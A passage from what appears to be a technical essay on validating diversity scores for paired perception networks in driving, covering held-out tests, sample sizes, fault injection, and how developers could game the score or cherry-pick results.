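The second step is to test a score on data that were not used to build it. For example, the past designs used to develop the nuclear diversity score cannot also be used to test it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* followed a stricter practice by registering its hypothesis in advance, but it tested only whether failures are dependent, not a points scale.

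The fourth step is most likely to eliminate items. If a test on ordinary images already predicts which pairs fail together in snow, a question about pretrained weights adds no information. An item would be useful if it predicted which of two pairs with the same failure overlap on ordinary images would have more overlap in snow.

If an item's score has a correlation of 0.3 with joint misses, the experiment would need about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. No two pairs can share a network, so the developer would have to train about 170. Pairing fewer networks in every possible way produces more pairs but not proportionally more evidence, because one poor network affects every pair it belongs to. *Different Models, Shared Failures* accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related models when estimating uncertainty.

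Training that many small image classifiers is feasible. Training that many full-size driving networks would be very expensive, and results from small classifiers might not apply to them. An industry body could share the cost, but the developers would have to give it their models.

Researchers can create some faults on purpose, which reduces the need to wait for unusual conditions. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a study with injected faults to set their thresholds. For detectors, researchers could mislabel some wheelchair users in one training set, train both networks of some pairs on it but only one network of other pairs, and count how often both networks in a pair miss a wheelchair user. This would show how much a shared labelling error increases joint misses, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

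Tieman and Markou found a weak link between the similarity of language models' answers and their shared errors, which is the closest existing result. A comparable result for perception would be a good start, but it would cover only the changes the researchers thought of. Still, an item that worked across ten different changes would deserve more trust for an eleventh.

### Designing to the score

Once an item earns credit, developers have a reason to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. A company could split one collection of images in half to earn a point for separate training data, although the two detectors trained on the halves might miss just as many pedestrians. Rewarding disagreement is worse, because the easiest way to make two detectors disagree is to make one of them bad. Awarding a point for models of different origin, without limiting the credit when origins are undisclosed,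 would reward suppliers for not disclosing what their models share.

Measurement can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains 50 pairs, each with a true joint miss rate of 80 per million, and tests each on 100,000 images. Each pair will have eight joint misses on average, but if the pairs' results are independent, there is an even chance that at least one will have two or fewer. In that case, by reporting only the best pair, the developer would present a rate at most a quarter of the true one without falsifying anything.

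To fix this, the assessor should keep a set of images that the developer has not seen, test only the final pair of detectors on it, and replace it once the results become known. The assessor should also limit each detector's own misses, so that a company cannot improve its diversity score by installing a worse detector.
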